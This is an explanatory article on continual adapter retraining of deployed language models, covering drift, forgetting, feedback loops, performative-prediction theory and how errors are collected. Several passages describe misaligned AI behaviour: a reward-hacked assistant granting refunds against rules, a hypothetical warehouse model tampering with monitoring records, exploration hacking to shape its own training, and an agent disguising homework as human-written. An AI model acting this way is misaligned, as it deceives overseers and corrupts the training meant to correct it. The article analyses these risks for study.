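# Continual adapter retraining in deployed language models: drift and feedback loops

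## How a deployed model is retrained with adapters, and what can drift

Continual adapter retraining corrects a language model that is already in use. The company that runs the model collects its recent mistakes, trains a small add-on set of weights (an adapter) to correct them, loads the adapter into the running service, and repeats the process with the next batch of mistakes. Each cycle is called a round. This steady correction is meant to keep the model close to what its users and developers want, but many small corrections can add up to behavior that nobody chose. The risk is greatest when the training data comes from the model's own outputs or from people's reactions to them.

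### Base model, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these by training the network on vast amounts of text, adjusting the weights a little at a time so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Shorter rounds of training then teach it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. After that, the weights normally stop changing. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praising a chatbot does not change them.

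Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, producing a second model as big as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated in *LoRA* that one copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, takes 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fine-tuned versions would take about 35 terabytes. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), is now the usual kind of adapter. It leaves the large trained model, called the base model, frozen and learns only a correction to it.

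Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that multiply the signal as it passes through the network. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is a small number called the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry, but training changes only B and A. For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.8% of the original. However, BA can then change the matrix's output along at most 16 directions out of 4096. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that useful corrections rarely need more.

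B starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training begins. An operator can keep the adapter separate or add BA into W. Adding it avoids any slowdown and can be undone later by subtracting BA. Hu and colleagues got the adapter file for GPT-3 down to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. At that size, a hundred adapters and their shared base model need 354 gigabytes.

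Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from a company that sells fine-tuning tools, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA did equally well, provided that it covered all the layers of the network. When the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, LoRA learned more slowly. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning, and a rough count explains why. A score of right or wrong carries about one bit of information, so 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each give about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has 3 million weights to store them in.

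A week's worth of errors will therefore usually fit in an adapter. The 0.8% is not a limit on how far behaviour can move, because in these settings a model can learn as much through a tiny adapter as through full retraining. However, the experiments were single training runs, so they don't show what happens by the tenth adapter in a row.

### One round, step by step

Take an online shop whose support assistant is a language model with an adapter. A round goes roughly like this:

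1. **Log.** The service stores its conversations, which version of the model produced them, and what happened next (the customer rephrased the question, say, or asked for a human).
2. **Select errors.** Staff or software pick out the conversations that seem to have gone wrong. Complaints are easy to find. Wrong answers that the customer believed are not.
3. **Grade or correct.** A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores the answers. Alternatively somebody writes the answer that the assistant should have given.
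4. **Train.** The training program adjusts A and B. The team can begin with an empty adapter, which loses earlier corrections unless their examples go back into the data, or carry on from the last adapter, which keeps earlier corrections along with any mistakes in them.
5. **Test.** The new adapter has to pass a release test, a set of checks that comes before any customer meets it.
6. **Swap.** The server loads the new adapter in place of the old one while the base model stays in memory. Engineers call this a hot-swap.
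7. **Watch.** The team compares complaints, refusals and so on with those of the previous version, and goes back to that version if it has to. The conversations it watches are also the log for the next round.

Step 4 can use several training methods. Supervised fine-tuning uses questions with good answers and makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question and pushes the model towards the one the grader preferred.

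The pace of retraining varies widely. Cursor, which makes a code editor, completes a comparable cycle in about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. However, Cursor updates all the weights rather than an adapter. At that speed, nearly all the training data is on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained.

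Adapters go live one at a time, so there is always a definite version to test. This makes adapter retraining less of a problem for safety evaluation than the case described in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026). The essay contrasts today's frozen models, whose safety evaluations stay valid until the next release, with a model whose weights change during use, so that users get a different model from the one evaluators certified. With adapters, an evaluation stays valid until the next swap. But the next swap may come within hours, too soon for an evaluation that takes experts several weeks.

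### What "staying aligned" means here

Alignment has many definitions, and a team that retrains an assistant every week should use one it can measure.

The first measure is how often the assistant does what the customer asked within the shop's limits. Staff can estimate this by reading a random sample of conversations. They also need two refusal rates, the share of harmful requests the assistant declines and the share of harmless ones it declines by mistake, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first. Honesty is harder to measure in general, but parts of it are easy. If the assistant tells a customer it has issued a refund, staff can check the payment records.

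Drift is an unintended change in the model's behaviour over several rounds of retraining. Suppose that the assistant correctly refuses 95% of a test set of 1,000 harmful requests, and that each round lowers that rate by half a percentage point. The sampling error on such a score is about 0.7 points, so a team that compares each version only with the one before can easily miss the loss every time. After twenty rounds, the score is 85%. To detect this decline, the team needs to compare every later version with a fixed earlier one, called a reference version.

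### Four problems that look alike

People tend to use "model drift" for at least four different problems that make an assistant's answers worse. Retraining helps with some of these problems and aggravates others.

The simplest kind of drift is a change in the world. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, an assistant whose weights haven't changed starts giving wrong answers. The natural remedy is more training on fresh data, and there is decent evidence outside language models that this works. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used Bosch data covering 25 product configurations over five years, in which new configurations kept entering production while the old ones stayed in use. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning. However, a maintenance model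 doesn't produce the sensor readings it later trains on, while a deployed language model can end up training on text it wrote.

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill or behaviour caused by training on something new. If the shop trains its assistant on refund errors, the assistant may get worse at Spanish or start giving out other customers' addresses. Safety behaviour can be lost in the same way because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses, refusals depend on the same weights as everything else. Training an adapter leaves the base model's weights W unchanged, but customers use a model with the combined weights W + BA, and that model can lack one of the base model's behaviours for as long as the adapter is loaded.

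A model can also learn the wrong target. If the shop uses customer ratings as the training score, and customers give high ratings to whoever grants them a refund, training will teach the assistant to grant refunds against the rules. The training works correctly, and the score goes up. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high training score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

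The model's own output can also contaminate the data used to train its next version, creating a feedback loop. Suppose the assistant once invents a "loyalty extension" to the return period. Customers hear of it and ask for it by name, and a few weeks later the logs hold hundreds of conversations in which both sides treat it as real. A grader that learns the shop's policies from those logs will mark the invention as correct. The loop can also remove data from the logs. If customers with difficult cases give up on the assistant, their cases disappear from the logs, and the next adapter will not be trained on them.

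A team with a reference version can tell most of these apart. If the world has changed, the reference version does worse on this week's questions but as well as before on the old test set. If the model has forgotten something, the new adapter scores below the reference version on that old test set. If the training target is wrong, the training score rises while results fall on an independent check, such as staff reading randomly chosen conversations. Contamination is the hardest to detect, because fresh test questions from the same logs may be contaminated too. To detect it, the team needs data that the model did not influence, such as conversations that human staff handled from start to finish.

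Real cases will often combine several causes of drift. In one scenario from the Oxford essay, users push back when a model refuses, most of them have good reasons, and a model that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less. User satisfaction is the wrong target here, and a feedback loop also forms if word spreads and more people push back. The scenario is a thought experiment without measurements, but each step is ordinary.

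### Memory, prompts and weights

Many deployed systems already appear to learn without any change to their weights. A chatbot that recalls a user's name has looked it up in a separate database and put it into its context, the text that the model reads before answering. Operators can also edit the prompt, the standing instructions at the start of that text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that the difference between changing the context and changing the weights matters for safety. An operator can delete a stored document that turns out to be harmful, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad lesson from a model's weights.

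Adapter updates are only partly reversible. An operator can remove a whole adapter at once but can't remove a single thing it learned. Removing the adapter also leaves behind the logs collected while it was live, which may already have been used to train the next adapter.

极客公园's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026), a Chinese industry overview, sensibly suggests keeping facts in memory or a searchable database, turning proven procedures into stored instructions or tools, and putting only stable, recurring behaviour into the weights. A Georgia Institute of Technology experiment, reported by Inc. Russia, fits this division. The researchers trained models on invented news from the 2030s, and Llama 3.1 answered questions about it with 73.67% accuracy, against 63.32% for one of the best rival methods. But lookup worked better for exact figures, such as the wind speed of an imaginary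 hurricane. By that standard, the shop's new return period should go into a document, while correcting the assistant's habit of arguing with customers is a better candidate for an adapter.

### How common it is, and why people want it

As of early December 2026, repeated weight updates after release are still the exception. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes the models that companies use as unable to learn continuously from those companies' know-how, so staff have to guide them repeatedly, like new employees. The startup it profiles refines prompts and leaves the frontier model unchanged. The best count of fine-tuning in deployed systems is a year old and small. Of the 20 deployed agents (systems in which a model carries out tasks with tools) that *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) studied in detail, 14 ran on off-the-shelf models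 with no fine-tuning, five used supervised fine-tuning and one used reinforcement learning. These figures include any fine-tuning, so repeated retraining must have been even rarer. The large developers do update their models, but they disclose little about how often.

The tools for continual adapter retraining already exist. 极客公园 reports that Fireworks AI can host hundreds of LoRA adapters on one base model and choose among them for each request, and that the cloud company CoreWeave bought OpenPipe, whose product automatically turned production logs into fine-tuning data. But according to the same overview, first published in July, no team had yet got the complete cycle to run by itself. Cursor may be an exception, depending on how much human repair one allows.

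Newer projects tend to include human approval. Noeri, a startup, plans systems that analyse their errors, revise their instructions and sometimes retrain models, with the customer's staff approving the changes, according to Inc. Russia. In November, researchers led from the University of Illinois had a 27-billion-weight model edit its own weights, and its best edit raised accuracy on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), so the gains did not build on one another and the result is not evidence about drift. The researchers also want a person to approve every new version.

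Demand for learning after release comes mostly from frustration with models that stay fixed. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups built around some form of it. Their main argument is that the same class of mistake comes back after someone patches the prompt. They also cite the expense of making a model reread the same documents in every session. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* adds that labs use 30 to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and that models learn nothing from this work even though deployment is where their real mistakes come to light. The essay argues that compressing experience into weights helps a model to generalise, and that a context which grows with every user does not scale. It takes seriously the opposing view that a long enough context could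 hold months of experience and make weight updates unnecessary.

Alignment hardly features in this case for retraining, and safety comes up mostly as a reason for delay. Gradient Flow expects memory and prompt changes to spread first, because teams will want answers about bad feedback, forgetting, poisoned data and rollback before they let a live model's weights change routinely.

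## Why frequent retraining might keep a model aligned, and the conditions it needs

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published an argument that frequent retraining keeps a model aligned. It covers only what he calls low-stakes settings, and it depends on conditions that a deployed assistant may not meet.

### The low-stakes argument

A setting is low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much. People then care only about the model's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. An assistant that helps customers track their parcels probably works in such a setting, but one that can wire money out of the company's account doesn't.

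Developers usually worry that a model will behave badly on inputs unlike its training data, so they try to foresee the difficult cases. In a low-stakes setting, where errors between retrainings are assumed to do little damage, they can wait for those cases to turn up. The model gets them wrong for a while, those cases are added to the training data, and the next version gets them right. The main remaining task is to determine which answers were right.

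Christiano also gave a formal definition, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply to an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Let the model make T decisions in a row. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of everything that follows if the model gives output y at step t and behaves in an aligned way ever after. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single output can make to U_t. Let k be the latency, the number of decisions the model makes before it has trained on a given one. The goal is a total value within

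O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned model would have achieved, where O means "up to a constant factor". The total loss can keep growing, but a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the loss, so the average loss per decision falls towards zero. The bound is useful only if ρk, roughly the most damage the model can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake.

The proof is short, assuming a perfect grader. Because U_t assumes aligned behaviour after step t, the total loss is a sum of one-step losses, each the gap between the aligned output and the actual one. A perfect grader would train the model to reduce these gaps. The rest of the proof comes from online learning, the theory of algorithms that learn while they act, where researchers call the total loss regret. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*,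 quote the standard bound for gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the error. Its regret is at most 1.5 × GD√T, where G limits how steep the error surface is and D is the width of the space of possible weights. The bound requires the surface to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms where training could get stuck.

Neural networks don't have convex error surfaces, so for a language model this last step is only a plausible guess. Christiano argues that if training can't find the best weights, aligned and unaligned models are affected alike, and the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find. One reader objected that a company should compare the model with whatever would otherwise do the job, such as human staff. That seems right for deciding whether to deploy a model at all, but it doesn't settle the narrower claim that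 a model which keeps training will keep catching up with its inputs.

### The conditions

For retraining to keep a deployed model aligned in this way, four things have to hold:

1. Each decision can do only a little harm, and somebody can reverse it.
2. The grader is right about which answers were good, including answers to new kinds of question.
3. The team finds a fault, trains on it and swaps the adapter before the harm adds up to something serious.
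4. The model can't corrupt the process that trains it.

Christiano made the low-stakes assumption to isolate an easier subproblem, working out how to reward the right behaviour, and left rare catastrophes for later. Another reader pointed out that this leaves more work than it seems to, because the grader has to cope with new situations even though the model no longer has to do so on its own. When the shop starts selling insurance, somebody has to know the right answers about insurance before retraining can teach them, and a model that grades its own answers may not know them.

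Christiano illustrated the risk of corruption in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, using a hypothetical model that runs a warehouse. Records of how well each week went are sent to a data centre and added to a training set months later. If the model's goal is good records rather than a well-run warehouse, it has a reason to tamper with the monitoring. Retraining won't correct this, because the falsified records show a good week. Users who game their feedback can also corrupt the records, even if the model isn't scheming.

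A model can also distort its training by avoiding certain high-scoring answers so that training can't reinforce them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. Their plan requires evidence that this isn't happening, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to get it yet. They also try to keep the stakes low. One copy of their hypothetical system talks to developers but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then the developers reset the whole data centre. Few customer-service departments would take such precautions. Even with them, Buhl and colleagues don't think their sketch supports a strong case for alignment today.

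Christiano thinks AI would still be frightening in some ways under the low-stakes assumption. Even if safeguards forced every large change to happen in thousands of small steps, things could get steadily worse if people couldn't understand the steps. Drift over many rounds of retraining would look much like that. Another reader later judged the low-stakes problem nearly solved, which is hard to reconcile with the open problems that Buhl and colleagues list.

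Another worry was that assuming low stakes would favour training methods that raise the stakes. Christiano holds that the assumption is about the task, so any danger the training method adds still counts. Adapter retraining adds danger because a bad adapter reaches every customer at once.

### What a week of errors costs

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that the shop's assistant makes one million decisions a day, and that a new fault appears in 0.1% of them: it skips an identity check when people ask about a new gift-delivery service. The team needs seven days to find the fault and fix it. The number of faulty decisions is

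1,000,000 × 0.001 × 7 = 7,000

If each wrong decision costs $5 to correct, a fault that causes 7,000 of them costs $35,000. One such fault a month would make 84,000 of the year's 365 million decisions wrong, or 0.023%, which most companies could tolerate.

The seven days start when the fault first appears, though, even if nobody complains until later. A fault that goes unnoticed for a year causes 365,000 wrong decisions, however fast the team can train. The calculation also assumes that the fix adds no new faults. If every new adapter introduces a fault as common as the one it removes, 1,000 decisions a day will go wrong indefinitely.

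Now suppose that one faulty decision in 10,000 does something irreversible, such as giving a woman's new address to a violent former partner. Over 7,000 faulty decisions, the chance of at least one such case is 1 − 0.9999^7000, or about 50%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the team would have to stop the fault after about 100 decisions, or within two and a half hours. The error rate is the same as before, but ρ, the most harm that one decision can do, is larger. If ρ is large enough, the bound allows losses that nobody would accept.

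*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem in general. Ordinary regret bounds allow any number of serious mistakes as long as the average loss goes to zero. If a mistake can be irreparable, the sensible goal is to maximise the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because a near-zero chance at any one step brings the whole product close to zero. The paper proves that, in the worst case, a learner that doesn't keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

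The positive result also assumes that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The learner can then ask for help less and less often and still end up almost as safe as the mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the learner acts alone when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. The shop could do something similar by sending unfamiliar requests for personal data to a member of staff, since waiting for the next adapter would be too late.

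### When the data responds to the model

The calculation above assumes that customers' questions don't depend on which adapter is live, but in a feedback loop, the adapter's answers affect what customers ask later. Christiano's U_t accounts for this in principle because it includes everything that follows from an output. In practice, a grader scores the answer without knowing how it will change next month's questions.

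The standard theory of such loops comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it changes the thing it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appears once that model is in use. In each round, the team picks

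θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ_t)

Each model is the best one for the data that resulted from deploying its predecessor, but deploying it changes the data again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its own deployment gives back the same model.

The simplest case has a single parameter, and data whose mean is 1 + e times the current parameter. The 1 is the part that doesn't depend on the model, and e measures how strongly the data follows it. With squared error as the loss, the best parameter is simply the mean of the data, so each round replaces θ with 1 + eθ. Starting from zero:

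| Round | e = 0.5 | e = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 6.11 |

With e = 0.5, the parameter's distance to 2 halves every round. With e = 1.1, each step is 10% bigger than the last, so the parameter never settles.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The loss must be smooth, with β limiting how fast its slope can change. It must also be strongly convex, which means that its upward curvature is at least γ everywhere. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, and the condition is that this factor is less than 1. In the example β equals γ, so ε must be below 1.

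Retraining more often can increase drift if customers' reactions keep pace with the releases, which complicates the advice to retrain quickly. With e = 1.1, each change is 1.1 times the previous one, so the total change after a year is 21 times the first change with monthly retraining and 1,410 times with weekly retraining. Smaller steps only slow this growth. If a team moves a tenth of the way to the new optimum in each round, each change is still 1.01 times the previous one.

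Adding data that the model doesn't influence helps retraining converge. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a version of the convergence condition for this case. If a fifth of the shop's training examples come from conversations that the assistant never influenced, the factor falls from 1.1 to 0.88 and retraining converges. But the stable point then moves whenever the outside world changes.

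Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses another remedy, a penalty δ on large parameters. Each round then changes θ to (1 + eθ)/(1 + δ), which converges as long as e lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With e = 1.1, a penalty of 0.2 is enough for convergence, but the parameter settles at 10. A penalty of 2.2 would bring it to about 0.48, so its size depends mostly on the penalty. Hardt accepts this. In a model with many parameters, the ranking of the alternatives survives, and if clicks depend 90% on the display order and 10% on quality, a suitably regularised system ends up ranking by quality. That is enough for a recommender system, but less reassuring for an assistant that has to get the size of a refund right. The nearest equivalent for an adapter is to penalise large entries in A and B, which pulls the model back towards its frozen base, though Hardt's proofs don't cover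 that case.

A team could also try to measure the feedback before it becomes uncontrollable. Hardt shows that, without a penalty, three consecutive models are enough to do this. In the example, the second change divided by the first is 0.5 in one column and 1.1 in the other. This works only if nothing else changes between rounds and the team has plenty of data. With limited data, each round adds sampling error and inherits the errors of earlier rounds, because a slightly wrong model produces slightly wrong data. In the one-parameter example, the inherited errors eventually raise the variance by a third when e = 0.5, but to more than five times its one-round value when e = 0.9. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) develops confidence regions that allow for this and tests them on simulated data and on a system that chooses which language-model responses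 to sample for its own training. Ordinary confidence regions could contain the stable point much less often than they should.

### Stable is not the same as good

Retraining with e = 0.5 settles at 2, although the data had a mean of 1 when the parameter was 0. Half of the final value comes from the model's own influence on the data. A test on fresh conversations would reveal no problem, because they also average 2. The shift may be fine if customers have really changed their minds, but not if they have only learned to ask for what the assistant tends to give.

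Researchers call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data it brings about. The stable point and the optimum coincide in the example above, but usually they differ. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on a visible feature, with strength μ, and partly on the model's parameter, with strength ε. The stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, these are about 0.14 and 0.25. The optimal model does better because its more extreme predictions make the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Performative optimality is therefore a poor definition of alignment as well, since a model can achieve it by making people more predictable.

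Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal points lie close together when the data responds only weakly. With a stronger response, the stable point can have the highest loss of all. This happens in one family of problems from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), where retraining still converges to the only stable point when the sensitivity is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. A team would struggle to notice this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking whether a model is stable takes only the data from that model, while checking whether it is optimal means comparing it with every other model on the data that each would produce.

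### Which assumptions language models break

Retraining can fail to converge if the loss isn't strongly convex, if it isn't smooth, or if the data responds too strongly to the deployed model. A LoRA adapter's loss isn't convex if the adapter improves on the base model at all. Flipping the sign of every number in the adapter's two matrices, B and A, leaves their product BA unchanged, so the flipped adapter behaves identically to the original. Halfway between the two is an adapter made up entirely of zeros, which is the base model without any correction. If the loss were convex, it couldn't be higher at this halfway point than the average of the two ends, but it is higher because the base model performs worse than the trained adapter.

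The data may also change abruptly in response to a small change in the model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the data is 1 when the parameter is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo describe a real case in Wisconsin, where schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff. A shop that transfers customers to staff when the assistant's confidence falls below a set score would create a similar jump. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic theory also treats the data as a response to the current model alone, but customers' behaviour also depends on what they remember of earlier versions.

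Farina and Perdomo found a way to achieve stability without assuming anything about how the data responds to the model. A single stable model may not exist, and even if it does, finding it can be computationally infeasible. A team can instead keep every version it has trained and pick one at random for each request. If the training method has low regret, this mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. In the example that alternated between 1 and 0, training each version on all past data instead of only the latest batch makes the mixture settle around one half, which is also the optimum.

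Adapters make such a mixture practical because many of them can share one base model. But the low-regret guarantee for gradient descent again assumes a convex loss. The mixture would also keep sending some customers to old versions that still have the faults the team retrained to remove.

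## Collecting recent errors and turning them into training data

Retraining can correct only the errors a team finds. Errors that are easy to find differ from the rest, and an adapter trained on them can make the assistant worse at ordinary requests.

### How errors come to light

Automated checks take the least effort. A script can check that a promised refund appears in the payment records, that a file has the right format, or that software passes its tests, but it can't tell whether an apology was tactful.

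People can judge whether a model's answer was correct, though slowly. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb made this part of its support staff's ordinary work. The system drafted two replies to a customer's message. The employee picked the better draft, noted whether they used it and why, rated the documents behind it and listed any that were missing. Forty employees labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each, and the time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks. This method also covers cases where nobody complains, and the labels come from people who have to send the customer a correct answer anyway.

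Complaints are easy to collect, but they are rare and vague. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers about 2,000 questions a week from NVIDIA's employees. Over three months, employees gave 495 thumbs-down and 729 thumbs-up ratings, together covering roughly 5% of the answers. A thumbs-down doesn't show which part of the system failed. The assistant sends each question to one of seven specialised components, rewords it and searches for documents. Shukla and colleagues traced 26 of the 495 complaints (about 5%) to the choice of component and about 3% to the rewording, and retrained the models for those two steps. More than 90% had other causes.

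Shukla and colleagues also had a language model search for questions sent to the wrong component. It flagged 140, of which 32 were real errors. They report the model's accuracy as 77%, but by their figures 77% is the share of flagged questions that were false alarms.

What a customer does next in the session can also indicate whether the model answered her question. A customer who rephrases her question probably didn't get an answer, but one who leaves may have either got what she wanted or given up.

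### Errors that nobody reports

Users don't seem to complain about most failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In another 12% the failure was clearly visible, and the rest were mixed. Often the model answered a slightly different question from the one the user meant, or gave a wrong answer so confidently that the user accepted it.

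The 79% may be too high, because many of the conversations consist of a single question and answer, which gives the user no chance to object. In longer conversations, the share was 50%. When newer models answered 2,000 of the old questions, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have complained about them.

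The errors collected also depend on which users complain. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sorted about 21,000 conversations by how skilfully the user worked with the model. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, partly because they attempted harder tasks, and 59% of those failures were visible. The least skilled users had failures in 24% of their conversations, and 12% of those were visible.

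Suppose that 5% of the shop's conversations are with highly skilled users, the rest are with the least skilled, and the same rates apply. Out of 10,000 conversations:

| | Conversations | Failures | Visible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most skilled | 500 | 320 | 189 |
| Least skilled | 9,500 | 2,280 | 274 |

The skilled users account for 12% of all failures but 41% of the visible ones. An adapter trained on visible failures would mostly improve the assistant for people who were already good at correcting it.

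### How an error set can mislead training

The collected errors can also be biased in one direction. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses ten valid refund requests and wrongly pays ten invalid ones. Only the customers it refused complain, so an error set built from complaints contains just those ten conversations, and the right answer in each was to pay.

Even though every correction in this set is right, an adapter trained on it alone can fit it perfectly by granting every refund. The assistant would then make 100 mistakes instead of 20, while complaints about refusals would fall to zero.

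Adding ordinary successes to the data makes this less likely. For the model that chooses a component, NVIDIA's team combined its 32 corrections with 729 other examples, removed duplicates, and used 60% of the remaining data for training and the rest for testing. But thumbs-up ratings are not a random sample of good answers, because people also choose which answers to praise.

Another remedy is to weight each error by one over its chance of being found. With the rates above, a visible failure would count about 8.3 times for the least skilled users and 1.7 times for the most skilled. This works only if the visible failures in each group resemble the invisible ones, which is doubtful when an error stays invisible because the user believed it. Weighting also can't correct for the wrongly paid refunds, which have no chance of turning up in complaints. Staff have to read a random sample of all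 conversations to find those.

### What to do with an error

Suppose the assistant tells a customer that opened headphones can't be returned, even though the shop accepts them. The team can use this error in several ways.

Someone can write the correct answer for supervised fine-tuning. This shows the model most clearly what it should have said, but the model also learns the writer's tone, answer length and habits, such as always apologising twice.

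The team can instead pair the bad answer with a better one. Choosing between answers is quicker than writing one, but people may overlook important differences. Zhao and colleagues found that when Airbnb trained its model on strongly preferred answers, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Keeping only the preferred answers that staff had used brought helpfulness to 0.718 and citation to 0.137.

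Scoring an answer takes even less effort, but a score of zero doesn't show the model what it should have answered. If all the model's attempts fail, reinforcement learning has no better attempt to favour.

Finally, someone can add a rule to the prompt, such as "We accept opened headphones within 14 days." The rule takes effect from the next conversation, and anyone can read or delete it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, counts such changes as continual learning too if they persist and come from the agent's experience. But a prompt can hold only so many rules, and a model may fail to follow the ones it has.

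In a rough comparison based on NVIDIA's results, a model with 8 billion weights chose the right component 14% of the time without adaptation, 86% after prompt-tuning, which adapts the prompt instead of the weights, and 96% with a LoRA adapter. The much larger model it was meant to replace also scored 96%. Replacing the larger model with the adapted one therefore made the system smaller and faster, but no more accurate on this test.

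### Learning from the next event

Sometimes the user's next message contains the correction. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such messages to train the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. A grading model scores each action +1, 0 or −1 based on what happened next, such as a reply, a test result or an error message. If the event also shows what the agent should have done differently, as when a user writes that it should have checked the file first, the grader condenses this into a hint.

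To train on a hint, the system compares two probabilities for each candidate word or word fragment v in the answer:

Δ = log p(v | prompt and hint) − log p(v | prompt)

Training makes v more probable if Δ is positive and less probable if Δ is negative. The model thus learns to answer without the hint as it would with it. If a hint raises a word's probability from 10% to 40%, Δ is log 4, about 1.39. The system caps Δ at 1 because bad hints can produce extreme values and destabilise training.

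Wang and colleagues tested this with three simulated users played by a language model. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first answer to suit the user three times in a row.

When the users shared one model, training on both scores and hints took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Two memory tools that leave the weights unchanged took 14.5 and 14.9. But when each user had a separate model, training on both took 15.0 sessions and each memory tool took 15.1, so training the weights had almost no advantage over the memory tools.

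These preferences are also unusually easy to detect. The teaching assistant was satisfied with at least 100 tokens (words or word fragments), and the teacher with phrases such as "well done!". The agent learned to disguise the student's homework about as quickly as it learned to write friendly comments. This illustrates a general problem with making user approval the goal.

### MetaClaw: rules at once, weights later

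*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) combines written rules with weight training. The system, which also works with OpenClaw, changes the prompt quickly and the weights slowly.

After each task, a grading model scores the full record of what the agent did. If the agent failed, MetaClaw adds the record to a collection of failures. Once there are enough failures, another language model reads them and writes new instructions, such as always backing up a file before changing it. For each later task, MetaClaw adds the most relevant instructions to the prompt.

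The model that writes the instructions receives only up to six failures at a time, each cut to the last 600 characters of the preceding conversation and the first 500 characters of the agent's response. Its prompt forbids duplicating existing instructions, but the published procedure has no step for deleting bad ones.

Runs that didn't fail go into a separate store with their scores. When the store holds enough runs and the user seems to be away, a cloud service trains a LoRA adapter on them by reinforcement learning, and MetaClaw hot-swaps in the new adapter. The user counts as away during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in their Google Calendar.

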